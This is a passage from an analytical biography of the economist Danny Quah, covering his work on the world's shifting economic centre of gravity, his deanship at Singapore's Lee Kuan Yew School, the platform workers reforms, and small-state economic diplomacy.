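The projection matters more than one would expect. New York and Beijing are both near latitude 40° north and almost on opposite sides of the globe. If they were the only two cities and produced equal amounts, their centre of gravity would lie deep under the Arctic, and the nearest point on the surface would be close to the North Pole, where nobody produces anything. Grether and Mathys project in this way, straight up from the middle of the Earth, and their centre duly travels from Iceland to the sea near Spitsbergen. The positions published for Quah's centre are much further south. They fit a different rule, which moves the point outward parallel to the plane of the equator until it meets the surface. Applying both rules to Grether and Mathys's coordinates gives quite different journeys:

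| Treatment of the centre | 1975–77 | 2002–04 | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left underground | 3,605 km from the Earth's middle | 3,317 km from the Earth's middle | about 1,000 km |
| Projected straight up | 67°N, 14°W (Iceland) | 75°N, 33°E (near Spitsbergen) | about 1,800 km |
| Projected parallel to the equator | 31°N, 14°W (off Morocco) | 30°N, 33°E (by the Suez Canal) | about 4,400 km |

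The longitude is the more dependable part of the result because it is the same under both rules. The distance is not dependable, since a movement of 1,000 km inside the Earth can become 4,400 km on the surface. The choice of rule also affects the answer to the question in Grether and Mathys's title. They answered "not yet", but the second rule puts the same centre on the edge of Asia.

A second choice is how to value output. Goods and services are cheaper in poor countries, so poor economies look smaller at market exchange rates than they do when economists correct for the difference in prices. Suppose the 3 to 1 output ratio in the two-city example is at market rates, and prices in the eastern city are half those in the western one. The corrected ratio is 3 to 2, which moves the centre from 18° to 34° although nothing has changed in either city. At market rates, the centre also moves whenever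 the dollar rises or falls. *The world's economic centre of gravity*, a later study covering 1970 to 2014, used market rates and placed each country's whole output at its geometric centre. The study notes that this is a problem for large countries. China's geometric centre, for example, is in Gansu province, more than 1,500 km west of Shanghai.

The extrapolation is also sensitive to the growth rates assumed. If the eastern city starts with a third of the western city's output and grows 4 per cent a year faster, it catches up in 28 years, but at 2 per cent faster it takes 56. A forecast for 2050 based on growth rates from before 2008 could therefore get the direction right and still miss the date by decades. Quah had warned against reading his long-run income distributions as forecasts, and the same caution applies here.

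### The forecast and later estimates

Other estimates published around that time also showed the centre moving east. Grether and Mathys extrapolated their own series to put it on the coast of the Yamal peninsula, in northern Russia, in 2030. That is at about 70° east, well on the way to the longitudes Quah expected for 2050. HuffPost Canada (2012) reported a McKinsey Global Institute study that put the centre in central Asia a thousand years ago, in northern Europe by 1900 and in the North Atlantic by 1950. McKinsey expected it to return to Asia within a few decades. Grether, Lutzelschwab and Mathys followed output and population from the year 1 to 2010. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because China's boom dominates any forecast made in those years, and figures for medieval output are rough reconstructions.

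Popular accounts were bolder. LSE's *Danny Quah's The Great East Shift featured in The Economist's eye-catching statistical* (2015) quoted The Economist's expectation that the centre would reach Bandar-e Mahshahr, an Iranian city at the head of the Persian Gulf, by 2015. A post on an LSE blog described the centre as already in the Gulf, having moved 5,000 km in 30 years. But the city is 23 degrees of longitude east of Bucharest, and to get there from its 2008 position the centre would have had to move considerably faster than it had since 1980. The crisis did speed it up for a time, by shrinking Western economies while China's grew.

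The centre's movement east has probably slowed since. The centre moves when countries' shares of world output change, and the change in a country's share is roughly that share multiplied by the country's lead in growth over the world. In 2010 China had about 9 per cent of world output at market rates and a lead of about 6 points, enough to add half a point to its share in a year. By 2024 it had about 17 per cent and a lead of 2 points, which would add a third of a point. But China's share at market rates fell after 2021, because of falling prices at home and a strong dollar, while the United States' share rose. When output is corrected for prices, Asia's share has kept growing. Quah's forecast still looks right about the direction, but the projection for 2050 is best taken as an illustration of what would happen if the old growth rates lasted.

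### Where the people are

In 2013 Ken Myers drew a circle about 8,000 km across on a map of Asia and pointed out that more people lived inside it than outside. Quah looked for the smallest such circle. In "The World's Tightest Cluster of People", first posted in September 2015, he cut the diameter to 6,600 km, with the circle centred on Mong Khet, a township in eastern Myanmar. The circle takes in China, India and most of south-east Asia. It covers less than 7 per cent of the Earth's surface, and much of that is sea.

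The circle helps explain why the economic centre moved east. If every person produced the same amount, the centre of output would coincide with the centre of population. Grether and Mathys found that the centre of population hardly moved between the 1970s and the early 2000s, staying under the borderlands of Kazakhstan and western China while the economic centre edged towards it. Seen this way, the shift east happened because a few very populous countries were catching up. In his twin-peaks matrix, Quah had counted each of them as one country, regardless of population.

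### Columns and lectures

Quah (2011) argued in *Our exports now go mostly to slow-growing countries* that Britain sold too much to economies whose demand was hardly growing, and should turn to the emerging ones and make more of its universities and creative institutions. The LSE post used Germany as the model. German exports to its neighbours and to the United States had collapsed in the crisis, but Germany kept growing by selling to China and the rest of developing Asia. Between 2007 and 2012, according to the same post, China added more than three times as much to the world economy as the United States did. This was good advice for the time, though Britain largely lacked the machinery and cars that Germany could sell to a country building factories. China has since become a competitor to German industry as well as a customer.

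He also wrote about domestic policy, and in August 2012 he urged George Osborne, then Britain's chancellor, to loosen the austerity programme. But most of his public work was about China. In January 2012 he wrote in The Guardian that rebalancing the world economy need not be painful if China were simply allowed to grow. That December, Hanban, the Chinese government body behind the Confucius Institutes, gave him an award for individual performance.

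Quah's lectures gradually moved from where the world's output was produced to who should lead the world. He gave a TEDx talk, "Global Tensions from a Rising East", at the LSE in March 2012, and spoke on "Economics, Democracy, and the New World Order" in Kuala Lumpur in August 2014. Global Policy, announcing another of his lectures, described the danger that as the old powers weakened, nobody would have the strength or legitimacy to uphold international rules. Quah was to ask whether a world order needs a dominant power at all, a question that became one of his main subjects in Singapore.

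## The Lee Kuan Yew School, 2016 to 2026: dean, policy adviser and scholar of small states

Quah moved to Singapore in July 2016 to take up the Li Ka Shing chair at the Lee Kuan Yew School, part of the National University of Singapore (NUS). A year later he became vice dean for academic affairs. The founding dean, the former diplomat Kishore Mahbubani, retired at the end of 2017. According to NUS's *Kishore Mahbubani to retire as LKY School Dean* (2017), an acting dean was to serve in the interim. Quah became dean in May 2018.

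Quah stepped down as dean at the end of June 2025. NUS's *New leadership appointments* (2025) named the economist Leong Ching as acting dean, and Joseph Liow, a scholar of international relations, became dean on 15 October, according to NTU's *New dean for Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy appointed* (2025). Quah then took a year's sabbatical. He had planned to spend about six months in Washington but found that people there mainly wanted his view from Asia, so he stayed in Singapore and travelled, as he wrote in *LKYSPP 2025/2026 Sabbatical* (Quah, 2026). He became director-designate of the school's Asia Competitiveness Institute on 1 August 2026 and director on 1 October, according to the school's *Leadership Transition at Asia Competitiveness Institute (ACI)* (2026).

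### The record as dean

The fullest account of the deanship is Quah's own *Li Ka Shing Professor in Economics* (Quah, 2025), written in December 2025, in which he reported on his work since 2023 and applied to renew his chair. He therefore had a reason to show his record at its best, though he also included some failures.

Quah lists among his achievements a February 2023 gift from the Low Tuck Kwong Foundation, named after a coal tycoon, which he calls the school's largest in nominal terms. He is right by a narrow margin, since Tan (2025), in *Universities and hospitals get the largest multimillion-dollar donations in Singapore*, put it at S$101 million, against S$100 million from the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing in 2007. Adjusted for inflation, the 2007 gift was worth considerably more, and the government had agreed to match it dollar for dollar, according to the Li Ka-shing Foundation's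 *S$100 million gift made to the Lee Kuan Yew School* (2007). The 2023 gift pays for scholarships and for training Asian officials.

By Quah's own account, the endowment was also close to 30 per cent larger when he left than when he began. That is growth of a little under 4 per cent a year over seven years, including the gift, which is respectable but not spectacular for a fund that also has to cover spending.

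Tenure is the weakest part of the record. Joelle Fong and Selina Ho were promoted to associate professor with tenure in 2025. Quah notes that these were the first internal tenure awards since 2018 because the school had put nobody forward in between. Two bids for full professorships failed, and two more tenure cases were still under way. Young academics usually come up for tenure about six years after appointment, so part of the gap must be due to hiring before he became dean.

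Quah's main organisational change was the new Institute for Governance and Leadership, which gave practitioners their own unit within the school. He had found that asking academics and practitioners to combine research with professional training put both under strain. With the institute, the school could do both jobs without requiring any individual to do so. The institute's programmes include a fellowship of five to six weeks for senior leaders and a course for Indonesian mayors and regents, according to the school's *About the Institute for Governance and Leadership*. The division of labour is sensible, though it postpones the full integration that Quah thought might be ideal.

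He had suggested another innovation, the Festival of Ideas, before he became dean. Guests at the first, in November 2019, included the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman and Indonesia's finance minister, Sri Mulyani. The festival now takes place every other year, and NUS listed it among the main initiatives of his tenure. The university also called him "a visionary and transformative leader", but it did so in a farewell announcement, which is weak evidence of how well he led the school.

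### Platform workers

In September 2021 Singapore's government set up a committee to improve the protection of platform workers, the drivers and couriers who find work through a company's app. Goh Swee Chen, who chaired the Institute for Human Resource Professionals, headed the committee, and Quah was vice-chair. The Ministry of Manpower's *First Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Platform Workers* (2021) lists the committee's three subjects as savings for housing and retirement, compensation for injuries, and bargaining power.

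Singapore's law recognised employees and the self-employed, and platform workers resembled both. They chose their own hours, but an algorithm assigned their jobs and the company usually set the price. The Advisory Committee on Platform Workers' *Strengthening Protections for Platform Workers*, completed in November 2022 after consultations with more than 20,000 workers, recommended giving them some of the protections of employees without classifying them as employees. The scheme would cover workers over whom a company exerted "a significant level of management control", and so excluded taxi drivers who pick up passengers on the street. Quah defended this distinction at the press conference, saying that the "directed control" in ride-hailing made the relationship akin to employment, according to Malay Mail (2022).

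Injury compensation is one example of how the committee dealt with people who work for several companies. Suppose a courier earns S$1,000 a month from one food delivery company, S$600 from a second and S$400 from a third, and has an accident on a job for the third. That company must compensate the courier on the full S$2,000. This should be fair to companies over time, because a company that makes a fifth of all deliveries can expect about a fifth of the accidents, so its payouts should match its share of the work. The change was large for workers, since most companies that offered cover for death or permanent disability paid S$10,000 to S$30,000, while an employee could receive up to S$289,000.

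Savings were more contentious. In Singapore, employers and employees must both pay into a savings scheme, the Central Provident Fund (CPF). The committee estimated that a young full-time platform worker built up about a tenth of the CPF savings of an employee on similar earnings. It proposed raising contributions to the employee level over five years, with the change compulsory for workers under 30 and optional for the rest. Companies worried about the cost, and an earlier report in Malay Mail (2022) noted that some wanted to pay a lower rate than ordinary employers.

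Quah (2023) thought the cost manageable. In *Is Platform Work the Future of Work?*, he quoted the complaint that 90 per cent of every dollar already went to the workers, and replied that the new payments were a small fraction of true economic costs. But the committee had in mind annual rises averaging 3.5 percentage points for companies, or 17.5 points over five years. On 90 cents of earnings, that is nearly 16 cents, more than the 10 cents the company keeps. Contributions apply only to earnings after expenses, which reduces the bill, but customers or workers would still have to bear a good part of it. The committee warned that take-home pay might drop.

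The government accepted all twelve recommendations. The resulting law, which Quah's report calls the 2025 Act, is the Platform Workers Act 2024, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Platform Workers Act 2024 to fully come into force* (2024) makes clear. Its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2025, and the Ministry of Manpower's *Commencement of Platform Workers Act from 1 January 2025* (2024) sets them out:

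- Higher CPF contributions are compulsory for workers born on or after 1 January 1995. Older workers may opt in but cannot reverse the decision.
- Companies must insure workers against injury at the same level as employees.
- Workers gain a legal framework for representation, which the associations that spoke for them had lacked.

Companies must also issue earnings slips, according to Rajah & Tann's *Commencement of Platform Workers Act on 1 January 2025*. By December 2024, more than 8,000 older workers had opted in to the higher contributions. Singapore then had roughly 70,000 platform workers of all ages.

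Quah writes that a technical paper and a newspaper commentary by him helped drive the committee's discussions. They could have had only a limited influence, because the paper is from October 2022, a month before the committee reported, and the commentary came out in March 2023, after the government had accepted the recommendations. His part in the meetings and public consultations is better evidence of his contribution.

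### Globalisation gone local, and artificial intelligence

In the commentary, first published in The Straits Times and republished by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2023), Quah makes the larger claim that almost everyone may become a platform worker. He argues that in the 1990s computers became good enough at matching supply with demand for companies to split manufacturing into stages and send each to a different country. Smartphones now let companies split work in the same way within a city. Ride-hailing and food delivery came first, but any job that a company can divide into tasks could follow. Quah also warns that workers will turn their anger on their own society when the disruption is domestic, whereas those who lost their jobs to offshoring could blame foreigners.

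The mechanism is plausible, but the conclusion is too strong. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because it is costly to arrange every task through the market. Better matching lowers the cost of finding someone to do a task. It does much less to lower the cost of judging work whose quality shows only later, or of teaching newcomers what a long-serving colleague knows. Delivering meals is therefore far easier to contract out task by task than running a hospital ward.

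He took the same view of artificial intelligence (AI). Chia's *‘Protect the worker, not the job’, says Professor Danny Quah* reports that he told a summit on 25 September, in one of his years as dean, to "be very afraid" of AI and robots taking jobs, but said that the right policy was to "protect the worker, not the job". He said governments should let the technology destroy jobs and teach people to use it. Elsewhere he was more sceptical about retraining. GovInsider's undated *Singapore must ‘challenge’ people to build new skills* quotes him on the failed hope of the 1990s that displaced car assemblers would become programmers: "They will not do that." The two remarks are compatible only if governments find better ways to redeploy people, which he said they must do, without explaining how.

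No statement by Quah on AI from 2025 or 2026 is easy to find. He listed 33 engagements for July 2025 to April 2026. Most were about the fragmenting world economy, and none had AI in its title.

### Why open rules suited small states

Quah spent most of his research time in Singapore on this subject. A small state is what economists call a price-taker. It has to accept world prices and, by extension, the rules of the international system. This was no great handicap under multilateralism, in which many states deal with each other under common rules. Singapore had no large home market and could not set its own terms, but it could sell to everyone on the same terms as other countries. Quah argues that, as a result, such states became some of the world's most successful economies.

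Growth policy could then concentrate on supply. A small exporter that can sell any quantity at the world price can double its productivity, double its output and keep all its workers. If foreigners will buy only the old quantity, the exporter needs only half its workers after productivity doubles. Quah concludes that without such open-ended demand, boosting supply creates neither jobs nor wealth and "only raises unemployment". That conclusion is too strong, because it treats a partial closing of markets as a complete one. As Quah (2026) wrote in East Asia Forum, the rest of the world already trades far more with itself than with the United States.

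### Align, acquiesce or mitigate

Economic statecraft is the use of trade, finance and sanctions by states, usually great powers, to influence other states. Quah's name for the counterpart open to small states is economic diplomacy. Quah (2026) gives it a modest aim, which is to avoid becoming collateral damage in the conflicts of major powers. He distinguishes three strategies. Faced with a new American tariff, for example, a small exporter could do any of the following:

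- Align, by offering one great power its support in return for relief, or by positioning itself somewhere between the rivals.
- Acquiesce and adapt, by accepting the tariff and reforming its own economy to cut costs.
- Mitigate, by looking for ways to weaken the pressure itself, such as new trade arrangements with other countries in the same position.

Quah borrowed "adapt" and "mitigate" from climate policy. In *Inadvertent Cooperation in a G-minus World* (2025), he explains that a country's best choice depends on how much of the world order it can shape and how much it must take as given. A country can align or acquiesce alone, but mitigation works better in a group. In *Concede or resist?*, a September 2025 commentary on President Trump's tariffs, Quah argued that many countries were already mitigating.

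He calls the group version "pathfinder multilateralism", in which a few willing states adopt common rules and let others join later. In *Third Nations Can Piece Together a Ruptured World Order* (2026), he takes the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the trans-Pacific trade pact known as the CPTPP as models. The result would be a "G-minus" world, which has rules and institutions but no great power sponsoring them.

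Such a coalition has to be incentive-compatible, meaning each member does better by keeping the rules than by breaking them. Suppose open trade is worth 3 to each of two countries if both stay open, a country that opens alone gets 0, and a country that closes gets 1 whatever the other does. Neither will open first, but once both are open, neither wants to leave, so the coalition only has to get them to open at the same time. If closing while the other stays open were worth 4, both would be tempted to cheat, and the coalition would need a way to punish cheating.

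Trade theory partly supports Quah here. A large country can gain from a tariff by forcing down the price of its imports, while a small one that cannot move world prices usually only hurts itself. Small states therefore have less reason to cheat. In a paper from April, Quah (2026) makes the related argument that the states most exposed to disorder have the strongest incentive to rebuild the system.

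His boldest proposal is a supply-chain syndicate, in which countries share the profits of making a product together. It responds to the "China shock", the hypothesis that Chinese exports permanently destroy jobs in the countries that import them. For example, if moving a stage of production from one member to another raises joint profits from 100 to 120 but cuts the first member's profit from 50 to 20, the second member's profit rises from 50 to 100. The second could then pay the first 40, leaving each with 60, which is 10 more than before.

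Countries might well sign such an agreement before they knew who would win, but afterwards the winner would have a reason to leave. Quah concedes that the syndicate needs a stronger multilateral agreement than now exists. The syndicate would also have to get the money to the displaced workers, and he observes that governments fail to redistribute the gains from trade at home.

### Hedging and middle powers

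Many governments in Southeast Asia prefer to hedge, which Quah treats as a form of alignment. The case for hedging is that rival powers compete for friends. *The QUAD Is Helping Small States Gain Leverage In The Indo-Pacific*, published in The National Interest, described a series of visits by American and Australian ministers in 2021 as an opportunity for small states to make economic gains. A state can also hedge without reaching an agreement with anyone else. But hedging gives it leverage only while both rivals tolerate it, and a state has little to bargain with when a tariff is imposed on everyone.

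Others look to middle powers, which have markets and armies that small states lack. Responsible Statecraft describes the idea of a "Fourth Pole" of India, the Gulf states and others, alongside the United States, the European Union and China. Quah replies that leadership must "escape the hierarchy of power" and rest on intelligence, networking and agility.

The history of the CPTPP supports both sides. It grew out of a 2005 agreement among Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, which fits the idea of pathfinder multilateralism. But it became important only when larger economies joined the talks, and Japan did the most to keep it going after the United States withdrew in 2017. Small states seem able to start such a coalition, but they probably need a bigger partner to make it important.

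### The dollar as a "red herring"

In October 2026 Quah applied the same thinking to money, arguing in *Discussion of Eswar Prasad "Features and Fragilities of the International Monetary System"* (Quah, 2026) that dollar dominance could well be a "red herring". Any power whose currency the world depended on could use it as a weapon in similar ways, he argued, so other countries should be largely indifferent to which currency it was. They should care more about how the system distributes its benefits, such as easy borrowing and payment, and its burdens, including exposure to coercion.

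This is a good argument against replacing the dollar with another single currency. It is less persuasive against a system of several currencies, because a country cut off from one could turn to another. Some dominant powers are also more likely than others to use their currency as a weapon. Quah has considered alternatives too. The following month he published a paper with G. Chin and J. O'Neill on the feasibility of a currency and payments system for the enlarged BRICS group of emerging economies.

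Quah has published most of this work in working papers, book chapters and magazines, and he admits that he would not advise younger scholars to do the same. As evidence of the work's influence, he cites a Singaporean minister's praise and his own impression that official statements now show more confidence in what a small state can do. He grants that this view is "likely not unbiased". In *An LKYSPP Economic Diplomacy Initiative* (2026), he proposed a research programme on the subject.

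### Growth and social mobility

Quah's other main subject in these years was how people rise out of poverty. The "Great Gatsby curve" is the finding that countries with more inequality have less social mobility, usually meaning that children's incomes depend more closely on their parents'. Quah contrasts this with a "growth-mobility curve". Using cross-country data, he concludes that economic growth improves mobility regardless of its effect on inequality, because growth affects mobility more than inequality does. He states this result without numerical estimates in his 2025 report. He presented it that year at a Singapore government conference, where Raj Chetty of Harvard drew on the Gatsby curve in a parallel lecture.

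Both curves can be right if they measure different things. Suppose the poorer half of a country earns 20 out of a national income of 100, and a generation later earns 30 out of 200. Its share has fallen from 20 to 15 per cent, so inequality has worsened, but its income has grown by half. Most children may be better off than their parents were, even if no family has moved up or down the income ranking.

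But growth does not always dominate even on that measure. In *The Fading American Dream* (2017), Chetty and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents had, against 50 per cent of those born in the 1980s. Restoring the faster growth of the past would have raised the second figure to 62 per cent, while sharing actual growth as evenly as in the past would have raised it to 80 per cent. A pattern across countries also cannot show that growth is the cause. Quah had given the same warning about others' growth regressions in the 1990s.

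### International roles and honours

Quah has sat on the World Bank president's panel of economic advisers since 2024 and on the advisory board of the bank's Institute for Economic Development since 2025. In July 2025 his school helped organise the bank's annual conference on development economics, where he gave a keynote on reviving multilateralism. He also belongs to the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Geopolitics and to the research steering committee of the International Monetary Fund's Shanghai centre. He joined the Geopolitics council in 2018 according to his report and in 2019 according to his CV. Since 2020 he has been a member of Singapore's Social Science Research Council, which decides on large research grants.

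The International Economic Association elected him a fellow in 2023. He had served on its executive committee since 2017.
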